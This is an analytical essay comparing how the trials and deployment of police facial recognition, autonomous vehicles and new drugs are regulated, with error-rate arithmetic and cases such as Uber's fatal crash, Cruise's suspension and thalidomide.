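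The trials had other flaws as experiments. The Met planned carefully how to measure the software's technical performance, but had no clear plan for finding out whether it helped the police. Officers were trying to catch suspects and do research at once, and the two aims conflicted. In a research study, people who avoid the cameras are declining to take part, but to police they may look suspicious, and officers did stop some people for it. Some watchlist entries were out of date, so officers stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones. Fussey and Murray, whose findings the Met attacked, thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. They also point out that Berlin had run a trial with volunteers on the watchlist, which avoids most of these problems.

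In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges had objected that the force had probably scanned his face at a peaceful protest against the arms trade and while he was Christmas shopping (AI Now Institute, 2023). The court found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also breached its duty to promote equality, because it had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sexual bias. The judges reached this conclusion without clear evidence that the software was biased, so a British force that wants to use the technology now has to show some evidence about bias first.

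### The 2022 street test

The best evidence of that kind comes from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In July and August 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past the cameras at five live deployments in London and Cardiff, most of them several times. The police left them off the real watchlists, so their faces could not trigger a stop. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the laboratory later replayed the video against test lists, which combined the volunteers' photographs with up to 178,000 others. Because the laboratory knew who had passed the cameras, it could measure how often the system failed to recognise someone on a list. Police records cannot provide that figure, because in ordinary use nobody knows how many wanted people walk past unrecognised.

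At its default setting, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. It raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by who were not on the list when the list held 10,000 images, and for about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. Earlier versions of the software, made by the Japanese company NEC, had recognised about 72% of people on the list and raised a false alert for one in 1,000 passers-by.

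The setting matters because police can choose how close a match must be before the system alerts them. At the default threshold of 0.6, seven volunteers triggered a false alert against the longest list, too few to show any reliable difference between groups. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more false alerts, and Black volunteers triggered them significantly more often than white or Asian volunteers. Mansfield therefore recommends a threshold of 0.6 or above. At 0.64 there were no false alerts, but the study goes too far in giving the rate as exactly zero. By the rule of three, finding none among 401 people puts an upper bound of about 0.75% on the share of people who would trigger one against the longest list.

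Testers can reuse the same footage to evaluate other products without scanning another crowd. The National Physical Laboratory did this in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) and found that Corsight's system performed about as well as NEC's at a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale. At a threshold of 50, with a watchlist of 18,000 images, false alerts differed significantly between ethnic and gender groups, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable. The footage was all filmed on bright, sunny days, which limits the conditions it can test.

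Britain allows police to test facial recognition, but it has been slower to test some of the software they already use. Police have been able to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database by face since 2014. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) found bias in the database's search software. Police chiefs acknowledged the bias and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

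### Why laboratory accuracy is not a street error rate

Many of the accuracy figures that vendors quote come from laboratory tests such as those run by NIST, which tries algorithms on large collections of stored photographs. Live recognition on a street is harder because the system has to apply a threshold, which loses some true matches, and because people in a crowd hide one another from the camera. In Mansfield's study, NEC's software put the right person first in every search when it worked from still photographs, but recognised only 89% of people in the live video. The figure was 83% for volunteers under 20, many of whom were short and came on the busiest day.

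Even a rate measured in the street does not reveal how many alerts are wrong. That depends on how many of the people walking past are on the watchlist. If p is their share of the crowd, h the chance that the system recognises them and f the chance of a false alert for anyone else, then the share of alerts that are correct is

ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

Suppose 60,000 people pass a camera in a day and the police use Mansfield's default setting with a list of 10,000 images, so h is 0.89 and f is 1/6,000.

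| Watchlisted people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 53 | 10 | 16% |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |

The software is the same in every row. In the middle row, it raises a false alert for 0.017% of passers-by, and about two in three of its alerts are false. Both figures are accurate, so the police could quote the first and a campaigner the second. Much of the dispute over London's error rate is about which of these figures to quote.

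A shorter watchlist produces fewer false alerts, but it reduces the proportion of alerts that are false only if the police keep the people who are likely to walk past. If they cut the list to 1,000 images and it still includes the same six people who walk past, the system raises about one false alert for every five correct ones. If they cut it at random, about nine-tenths of the wanted people in the crowd are removed from the list too, and 65% of alerts are still false. Laboratory tests can't determine how many people on the watchlist will walk past, because that depends on who is in a particular street on a particular day.

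Officers then decide which alerts to act on, a step the laboratory did not test. It was a weak safeguard in the London trials, where officers stopped 22 people after checking the match on screen, and 14 of them had been misidentified.

### Accurate surveillance and the case for a full ban

Better accuracy would not satisfy everyone who wants a ban. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British campaign group, responded to the laboratory's results by objecting both to bias and to "suspicionless mass surveillance" that "turns us into walking ID cards". The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* warned that the technology would discourage people from taking part in civic life and expose them to immigration enforcement. An accurate system would do both more effectively. Greater Manchester Police accepted a version of this argument in 2018,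 when it stopped taking part in live scanning at a shopping centre because the number of people scanned was out of proportion to the few being sought.

Opponents also say that trials normalise the technology, and London's history fits that worry. The Met began with ten tests, was using the system in ordinary operations by 2022, and piloted fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. In New Orleans, officials proposed to legalise live alerts after officers had used them for two years. San Francisco's trial, however, ended in 2017 without leading to adoption. Three cities are too few to show how often a trial becomes permanent. Britain, which is outside the EU and its ban on most live identification by police, never banned either the trials or the use.

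Police reply that the technology catches dangerous people and that the right settings deal with the bias. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary of the 2023 results, stresses that differences between groups are not statistically significant at some settings. That is accurate, but there were so few false alerts that a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation likewise argued in Fortune (2019) that good oversight could ensure appropriate use.

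According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Croydon cameras led to 173 arrests, and the Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. The announcement also gives no number for false alerts or mistaken stops. The Met says live recognition has never led to a false arrest, but that claim does not cover mistaken stops, such as those of 14 people during the trials.

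Ministers are now both expanding live facial recognition and writing rules for it. They have put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans in England and Wales. In November 2026 they promised a law that would require independent tests for bias and limit use to occasions when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. If officers judge this well, a larger share of alerts would be correct. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a particular technology works well enough to use. When his statement appeared on 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

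## Permits to test and permits to deploy autonomous vehicles

London's police tested facial recognition during ordinary policing, so it was unclear exactly where the trial ended and use began. California law separates the two for autonomous vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and a company must complete testing before it can get a deployment permit. Until April 2026, the state issued these permits only for lighter vehicles and banned heavy autonomous trucks from its roads. The permits produced far more evidence than the ban did, but the driving they now require is much too little to prove a car safe, and for years the DMV asked companies for less information after deployment than during testing.

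### From a safety driver to paying passengers

A company begins with a permit to test with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel, watches the road and must be able to take over immediately. The next permit lets it test with nobody in the driver's seat. A deployment permit lets it sell or lease the vehicles, or carry people or goods for a fee. Companies that run driverless taxis must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission. The 2026 rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington.

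The boundary between testing and deployment is largely commercial. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the current testing rules, lets members of the public ride in a test car if nobody pays. The same trip could therefore change from a test to a deployment when the company starts charging for it. The boundary is even looser for freight. The adopted rules in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* make an exception for authorised testing programmes, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026) describes trucks with safety drivers taking produce from Fresno to Los Angeles under the testing rules.

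California's 2018 rules for driverless testing set no minimum mileage. The new rules, announced on 28 April in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require light vehicles to cover 50,000 miles in each of two testing phases and heavy vehicles to cover 500,000. A driverless car therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can carry paying passengers, and a driverless truck needs at least a million.

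A company with a deployment permit must apply again before making certain changes, such as operating in a new area, on a new type of road or at new hours, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For a light vehicle, each application requires another 25,000 test miles. A new version of the driving software is not among the listed changes, although it could change how a car behaves far more than an extra hour of service would.

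Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover hardware and software failures, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, risks specific to machine learning, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies submit a description of the evidence and need not hand over all of it, because much of it is long and technical. Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The DMV could learn much more from a good safety case than from a mileage total, but the company chooses most of what goes into it.

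If something goes wrong, the DMV can now restrict a permit without suspending it. It can reduce the number of vehicles, shrink the area where they operate, limit their speed, their hours or the weather they drive in, or require a human back in the vehicle. It can impose these restrictions immediately if there is an imminent hazard. These powers apply to both testing and deployment, so a regulator worried about one kind of road or weather can let a company keep learning about the others.

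### What 50,000 miles can show

By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a particular kind of event excludes only rates above about 6 per 100,000 miles. That bound is useful for minor faults but almost meaningless for deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, puts the American fatality rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 50,000 miles without a death would be compatible with a rate about 5,500 times as high.

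Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test driving alone, and that developers also need other methods, such as simulation, and ways to manage the remaining uncertainty.

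Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare a system's injury rate with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A system would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. At the human rate, an average driver has about a 96% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury, and a driver ten times as dangerous has about a 68% chance. Most systems ten times as dangerous as people would therefore meet the mileage requirement for cars without an injury. Over the 500,000 miles required for trucks, such a system would have only about a 2% chance of doing so.

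These calculations overstate what the tests can show, because they assume that the system stays the same throughout, while developers constantly revise their software. In the first phase, the crash record also reflects the combined performance of the computer and the safety driver. If the driver brakes in time whenever the computer fails to see a cyclist, the record won't show those failures. The regulator therefore needs to know how often the driver had to step in during that phase, and why.

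The mileage rule is best understood as a way to screen out immature systems. A company must show that its vehicles can work on the roads where it wants to use them, and crashes and breakdowns can come to light while the fleet is small. Evidence about serious injuries has to come from other sources, and most of it has come from deployment.

### Crash records of fleets in service

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service and has published most of the useful data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities, using police crash records adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo later extended the comparison to 96 million miles. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) instead used insurance claims, which don't depend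 on the police recording a crash.

| Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers in the same areas | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims | Staff of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re |
| 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Human drivers' crashes in the same cities | 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death | Staff of Waymo |
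| 96 million, to June 2025 | Human drivers' crashes in the same cities | 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 80% fewer with any injury | Waymo |

Waymo staff took part in every one of these analyses, which is a reason for caution. But the differences are large, and they appear in two quite different kinds of record. Because Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car, Di Lillo and colleagues also compared them with recent human-driven models, many of which have automatic braking. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. It seems very likely that Waymo's cars injured fewer people per mile than human drivers did on the streets where they operated. This conclusion does not extend to other companies' cars, or to snow and rural roads, where Waymo had driven little.

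Even 96 million miles is too few to compare the death rates of autonomous vehicles and human drivers. Average American drivers would have been involved in about one death over that distance, so a record of zero or two deaths would be weak evidence about the underlying rate.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. No child was hurt, so none of these cases would count against Waymo in a comparison of injuries. The fault came to light because an organisation outside Waymo had cameras on the buses and a reason to complain. Waymo issued a software recall that December.

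A state that allowed testing but never deployment would probably not have this evidence. Fares help pay for the miles, and few companies would run a fleet for 96 million miles without income just to measure its injury rate. When a product's serious failures are rare, a permanent ban on deployment also prevents most of the learning about its safety. A temporary ban does less damage if the state lets fleets grow gradually and collects good records as they do.

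### What each permit holder had to report

Before 2026, California required companies to report less about deployed autonomous vehicles than about those being tested, even though evidence from deployment was becoming more valuable. Companies with testing permits had to report each crash to the DMV within ten days and file an annual report on disengagements. The California DMV's *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a moment when the autonomous system switched off because it had failed, or because safe operation required a human to take over. The annual report also listed the miles each car had driven. None of these duties applied to deployed cars, for which companies had to submit little beyond a copy of any defect report they had sent to the federal government.

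| Report to the DMV | Testing, before | Testing, after | Deployment, before | Deployment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | State form | Copy of federal report | None | Copy of federal report |
| Disengagements | Annual | None | None | None |
| System failures | Only as disengagements | Monthly, with safety driver | None | Quarterly |
| Stranded vehicles | None | Monthly, if driverless | None | Quarterly |
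| Miles driven | Annual | Monthly | None | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | None | Monthly | None | None |

When a company moved its cars from testing to deployment, the DMV's annual figures no longer included them. Federal regulators have required crash reports from both kinds of fleet since 2021, but a crash count is hard to interpret without the miles driven. Ten crashes in a million miles is a much worse record than ten in 50 million. The DMV did not collect mileage for deployed cars, so outsiders depended on what the companies chose to publish or had to give the utilities commission.

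In 2023 driverless cars repeatedly blocked San Francisco's fire engines and ambulances, and the DMV's rules did not require the companies to report these incidents either. The fire department kept its own list, which had more than 50 incidents by August. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, would have required companies to report crashes, traffic violations and disengagements during both testing and deployment. The 2026 rules close much of this reporting gap. Since July 2026 police officers have also been able to issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours.

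The end of disengagement reports is harder to judge. An earlier draft would have made them monthly and much more detailed. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported that the DMV then replaced them with reports of system failures. The DMV said the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It has a good point, because a cautious company that told its drivers to take over early looked worse than a reckless one, and a company could improve its figures by testing on easy roads.

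The replacement is narrower, covering only cases in which a safety driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. Suppose the software is running as designed but misjudges the speed of an oncoming motorcycle, and the safety driver brakes. The company could reasonably decide that nothing malfunctioned and report nothing. The hard-braking reports might also miss the case, because they cover braking by the automated system. Disengagement counts were a poor way to rank companies, but the descriptions attached to them recorded near misses of this kind. The DMV could have stopped publishing the totals and kept the descriptions.

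Companies must report hard-braking data every month while they test, and must supply the previous 12 months of it when they apply to deploy. The deployment rules do not require it after that, so the DMV cannot check whether a fleet brakes more sharply after deployment than it did before. The monthly reports were due to begin 120 days after the rules took effect, so they will cover a few months at most by the end of 2026.

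San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) also objected that the DMV had dropped an earlier draft's requirement for a light or sign on the outside of the car to show firefighters and police whether it was driving itself and whether it would stay stopped. The DMV accepted the industry's arguments and kept only an indicator inside the cabin.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit. It refused to apply for one, arguing that its cars needed constant human supervision and so were not autonomous under California law. The permit cost $150, and other companies already held one. A week later the DMV cancelled the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor had publicly welcomed them.

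On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the federal crash investigator, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path afresh. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. By the time the software calculated that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer brake hard enough to avoid it within the limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed the system to leave emergencies to the human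 operator.

The safety driver was looking at a phone. The board named this as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It also blamed Uber, which had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and rarely checked whether drivers were watching the road. It criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too little. The state had no process for reviewing a company's safety plan before letting the company onto public roads.

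Herzberg's death is the clearest evidence in this field that a test can kill someone who never agreed to take part. California's permit might not have saved her. In 2016 the state required insurance, trained drivers and reports, but not a safety case, which might have exposed the missing pedestrian logic. The permit would, however, have produced a public record. Days after the crash, the New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's test cars in California averaged about 5,600 miles. The companies counted interventions differently, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

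Uber got a California permit in March 2017, but its first disengagement report under that permit was not due until January 2019 and would have covered only driving in California. If Uber had taken out a permit in 2016 and kept its fleet in California, its first report would have been due on 1 January 2018, 11 weeks before Herzberg died. Uber's disengagement figures for Arizona became public through a leak after her death.

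Uber later replayed the recording from the car's sensors through revised software, which began to brake more than four seconds before impact. Uber could easily have simulated a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk before the crash. The case therefore supports requiring companies to provide evidence from simulation before field trials, prove that safety drivers are paying attention, and produce reports that outsiders can read. California's permit was a mild restriction, and its main effect on Uber was that the company moved its cars to a state with weaker restrictions. A total ban on testing in California would have led every company to do the same at once.

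### Cruise keeps one permit out of three

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had all three California permits in 2023 and was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked it to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. It misclassified the crash as a side impact and, following its normal procedure, pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

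The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said they had not seen the part of the video in which the car dragged the pedestrian, but Cruise said it had shown them the whole recording. Cruise's first written report to federal regulators left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

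The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with safety drivers. This was a well-aimed response in principle, because an alert human at the wheel could have stopped the car's mistake. The restriction removed the danger and left the engineers free to correct the fault on real streets. But Cruise made little use of the permit, which had little value as the company lost the trust of its regulators and its owner, General Motors. Cruise halted all its driving across the country, restarted with human drivers in Arizona in 2024, and lost General Motors' funding that December.

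Road testing on any realistic scale would very probably have missed the fault. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, might occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile phase under the 2026 rules would have at most about a 0.5% chance of including one. Cruise had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver before the crash. An engineer who asked what the car should do with a person underneath it could, however, have tested the answer in simulation. A small fleet, honest crash reports and a regulator that can act within days protect people from faults this rare. The DMV took 22 days to act, and says it lacked the full account for part of that time.

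### Heavy trucks under a full ban

Until April 2026, California barred autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more from its roads, even for tests with a safety driver. Earl Adams, a former federal trucking regulator who now works for the autonomous truck company PlusAI, told FreightWaves in *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* that "ban" was too strong a word for a slow process of writing rules. The DMV called the restriction a prohibition in its announcement.

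The delay was partly political. Labour groups supported bills to restrict driverless trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one of them in 2023 while the DMV worked on regulations to lift the ban (Mishra, 2026).

FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* describes Californian autonomous truck firms that had to test in other states, such as Texas, which became the centre of the industry. Aurora, a leading developer, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, before it could legally test a truck on a Californian highway even with a safety driver.

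The ban protected Californians from whatever risk these trucks posed, and such protection is the best argument for restricting testing. A loaded truck can weigh 20 times as much as a car, so an early mistake could be much worse. But the ban also meant that the DMV gathered no crash reports, mileage or disengagement data on heavy autonomous trucks in California. It relied instead on written comments, its experience with cars and public hearings, which Adams says federal officials came to observe in 2023. These are reasonable sources for writing a rule, but the DMV could not learn from them how often a truck's sensors fail in the fog of the Central Valley.

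The new rules let California use evidence from the kind of testing that its ban kept out of the state. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each testing phase may come from other states, if the company supplies the reports that California would have required. Drivers in Texas and elsewhere therefore bore much of the early risk of testing that will now benefit California. As Gans describes, each government is tempted to leave the experimenting to its neighbours, and California could do so because Texas was willing to allow it. The evidence from other states is also incomplete, because companies have to report crashes and system failures only from the year before they apply. A company that had a bad year could delay its application until it no longer had to report that year.

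The remaining 100,000 miles in each phase must be driven in California. That is about 450 one-way trips on a route like Fresno to Los Angeles, which is roughly 220 miles. Those trips would expose a vehicle to the local traffic and hills, but probably not to every season's weather.

The DMV issued the first truck testing permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, in August 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that the permits came only days after the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) also covered the suit. The union's leaders had called the decision to allow driverless trucks "reckless" and demanded rules that put "accountability over experimentation". Jobs are a large part of the dispute, and safety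 data cannot settle that objection because safer trucks would threaten more jobs. If the union wins, companies will probably move their testing, and the data it produces, back to Texas.

### Stricter and looser states

California's rules are stricter than those of some states and looser than those of others. Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who advises the industry, told FreightWaves that at least 26 states have less prescriptive rules, and that many of them do not require a company to finish one phase before it starts the next. Texas tightened its approach somewhat with a 2025 law that requires companies to get state authorisation before they run commercial vehicles without a driver.

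New York State law long required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, which ruled out robotaxis, and companies needed special permission even to test. In August 2025 New York City gave Waymo its first permit, for up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, each with a trained specialist at the wheel and none carrying paying passengers. These limits keep the risk very low and let Waymo learn about the city's double-parked vans and crowded crossings, but the tests yield little information about injuries. If each of the eight cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would need more than 13 years to reach the 3.9 million miles without an injury that Kalra and Paddock's method requires, and the result would apply only to cars with a human ready to take over.

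## Drug trials, drug approval and the patients left out of trials

Drug law also separates testing from sale, and its history includes mistakes with both. Until 1962, the United States controlled the sale of new drugs but barely restricted how companies tested them. In later decades, regulators and companies kept children and women, including pregnant women, out of many trials, but doctors still prescribed the drugs to them.

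### Thalidomide before approval

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug damages the embryo. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that more than 10,000 babies were born with missing or shortened limbs, heart defects and other damage.

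In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill. The medical reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had joined the agency the month before, and her supervisors thought it would be an easy start. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey said that reviewers had 60 days to object before approval became automatic. She objected repeatedly, at first because many of the doctors' reports in the application were closer to testimonials than to studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal about painful nerve damage in long-term users. If a few months of the drug could do that to an adult, she reasoned, it might harm a fetus exposed for as long. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It declined to do a further study and offered a warning on the label.

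In November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide, and the following March it withdrew its own application. The restriction on sale had held, but thousands of Americans had already taken the drug. At that time a company could hand out an unapproved drug as "investigational" without first showing the FDA its plans. Kelsey's office had a list of 30 or 40 investigators and assumed it was complete, but more than 1,000 doctors had the tablets. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* gives the number as 1,231. Tantibanchachai reports that Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets, which the doctors gave to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. The company's salesmen said that approval was close and told many doctors not to worry much about keeping records.

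Kelsey recalled that the FDA linked ten affected births to thalidomide tablets from the American trial and at least seven more to tablets that mothers had obtained abroad. Tantibanchachai attributes all 17 to the trial, apparently by combining the two groups. Both numbers are minimums, because investigators could not count miscarriages and some doctors had given tablets to patients they never saw again. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, a page on a survivors' website, adds that several American companies had distributed unmarked samples over more than five years.

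Even a small trial with good records might have exposed the danger. Estimates of the risk from taking thalidomide in the sensitive weeks of early pregnancy start at about 20%. At that rate, 14 exposed pregnancies would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected baby, and the limb defects are otherwise so rare that two cases would stand out. One of Merrell's investigators delivered deformed babies, but nobody linked the defects to the drug at the time. A German researcher, H. Weicker, wrote to American hospitals asking whether they had seen an increase in such defects, and only Cincinnati, where Merrell had its headquarters, reported cases. Weicker believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States and would therefore have caused defects all over the country, so he discounted the Cincinnati cases.

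### The 1962 law and the rules for testing

The scandal revived a stalled drug bill, and Congress passed it unanimously in 1962 as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and approval was no longer automatic. Kelsey thought the law changed testing most. Before giving a new drug to anyone, a company had to send the FDA its laboratory and animal results, its plan for the trial and the names and qualifications of the investigators. It had to report alarming side effects immediately. Investigators had to keep records and obtain patients' consent. Senator Jacob Javits added the consent requirement at the last minute, after the FDA's survey of doctors showed that many mothers had not known the drug was experimental.

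The new rules restricted testing, but they also made it much more informative. Merrell had learned very little from its 20,000 patients because nobody was systematically recording what happened to them. Critics of the law point to the drop in new drugs. Tantibanchachai gives an average of 46.2 approvals a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. The drop is a poor measure of what patients lost because of the testing rules, since it also reflects the new demand for proof of effectiveness, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

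### From the first dose to approval

Today, a company that has finished its animal studies files an investigational new drug application. It may begin human trials 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that blocks a new trial or suspends a running one. The FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if it has too little information to judge the danger. In later phases, it can also stop a trial whose design is plainly too poor to answer its question. A partial hold might forbid only the highest dose. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) found in *Investigational New Drug Applications* that the FDA's drug centre put on hold about 9% of the applications it received in one year.

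Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and show how the body handles the drug and what doses people can tolerate. In phase 2, investigators give the drug to up to several hundred patients and look for signs of benefit and common side effects. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The company then applies to the FDA for approval. If the FDA approves the drug, the company must keep reporting side effects after it goes on sale, and the agency may order further studies.

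| | Clinical hold before the first human trial | Refusal to approve after phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who have taken the drug | None, unless another country allowed a trial | Hundreds or thousands of volunteers |
| What the company knows | Effects on cells and animals | Workable doses, common side effects, some evidence about benefit |
| What remains unknown | Almost everything about its effects on people | Rare and slow harms, and effects on groups left out of the trials |
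| How to learn more | Answer the FDA's objections or test abroad | Run another trial |

A company that is refused approval therefore still has a good deal to work from. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs, 2000–2012* (Sacks et al., 2014) covers 302 applications for entirely new drugs. The FDA at first turned down half of them, then later approved 71 of those 151 drugs, typically after a little more than a year. Some of the refusals were due to doubts about the dose, which another trial could settle.

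A hold is useful against an immediate danger, but a long one leaves the drug's effects on people unknown, so it is a bad way to settle whether a drug is safe. A hold would have helped in 1961, because the FDA could have ordered every investigator to stop when the news about thalidomide came from Germany. Instead it relied on Merrell, which wrote to the investigators named in its application that December and to the rest only in February or March.

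### What trials miss

If none of the 3,000 people in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the rule of three excludes only risks above about 1 in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, up to about 1,000 of them could still suffer that side effect.

The rule also assumes that someone would recognise a case as the drug's effect. A heart attack in a 65-year-old would not stand out the way sudden liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old would. Suppose 1% of a drug's users would have a heart attack each year without it, and the drug raises that to 1.5%. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of statistical significance. Among a million users, the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

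The painkiller Vioxx had a fault of this kind. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after millions of people had taken it. Graham and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death*, estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, a rough figure based on relative risks and the number of prescriptions. Widespread use did not by itself establish that Vioxx harmed the heart. A trial in 2000 had found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but Merck argued that the other drug protected the heart. The decisive evidence came from a later trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported that 46 of the 1,287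 people taking it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 taking a placebo. Because people were assigned at random to Vioxx or a placebo, Merck could not attribute this difference to another drug protecting the heart.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) measured how often new risks come to light after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, they followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. They found 123 safety events, affecting 71 of the drugs, or 32%. The events were three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and 59 public safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Events were more frequent among psychiatric drugs, biological medicines, drugs the FDA approved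 close to its review deadline and drugs with accelerated approval, which the agency grants on early signs of benefit.

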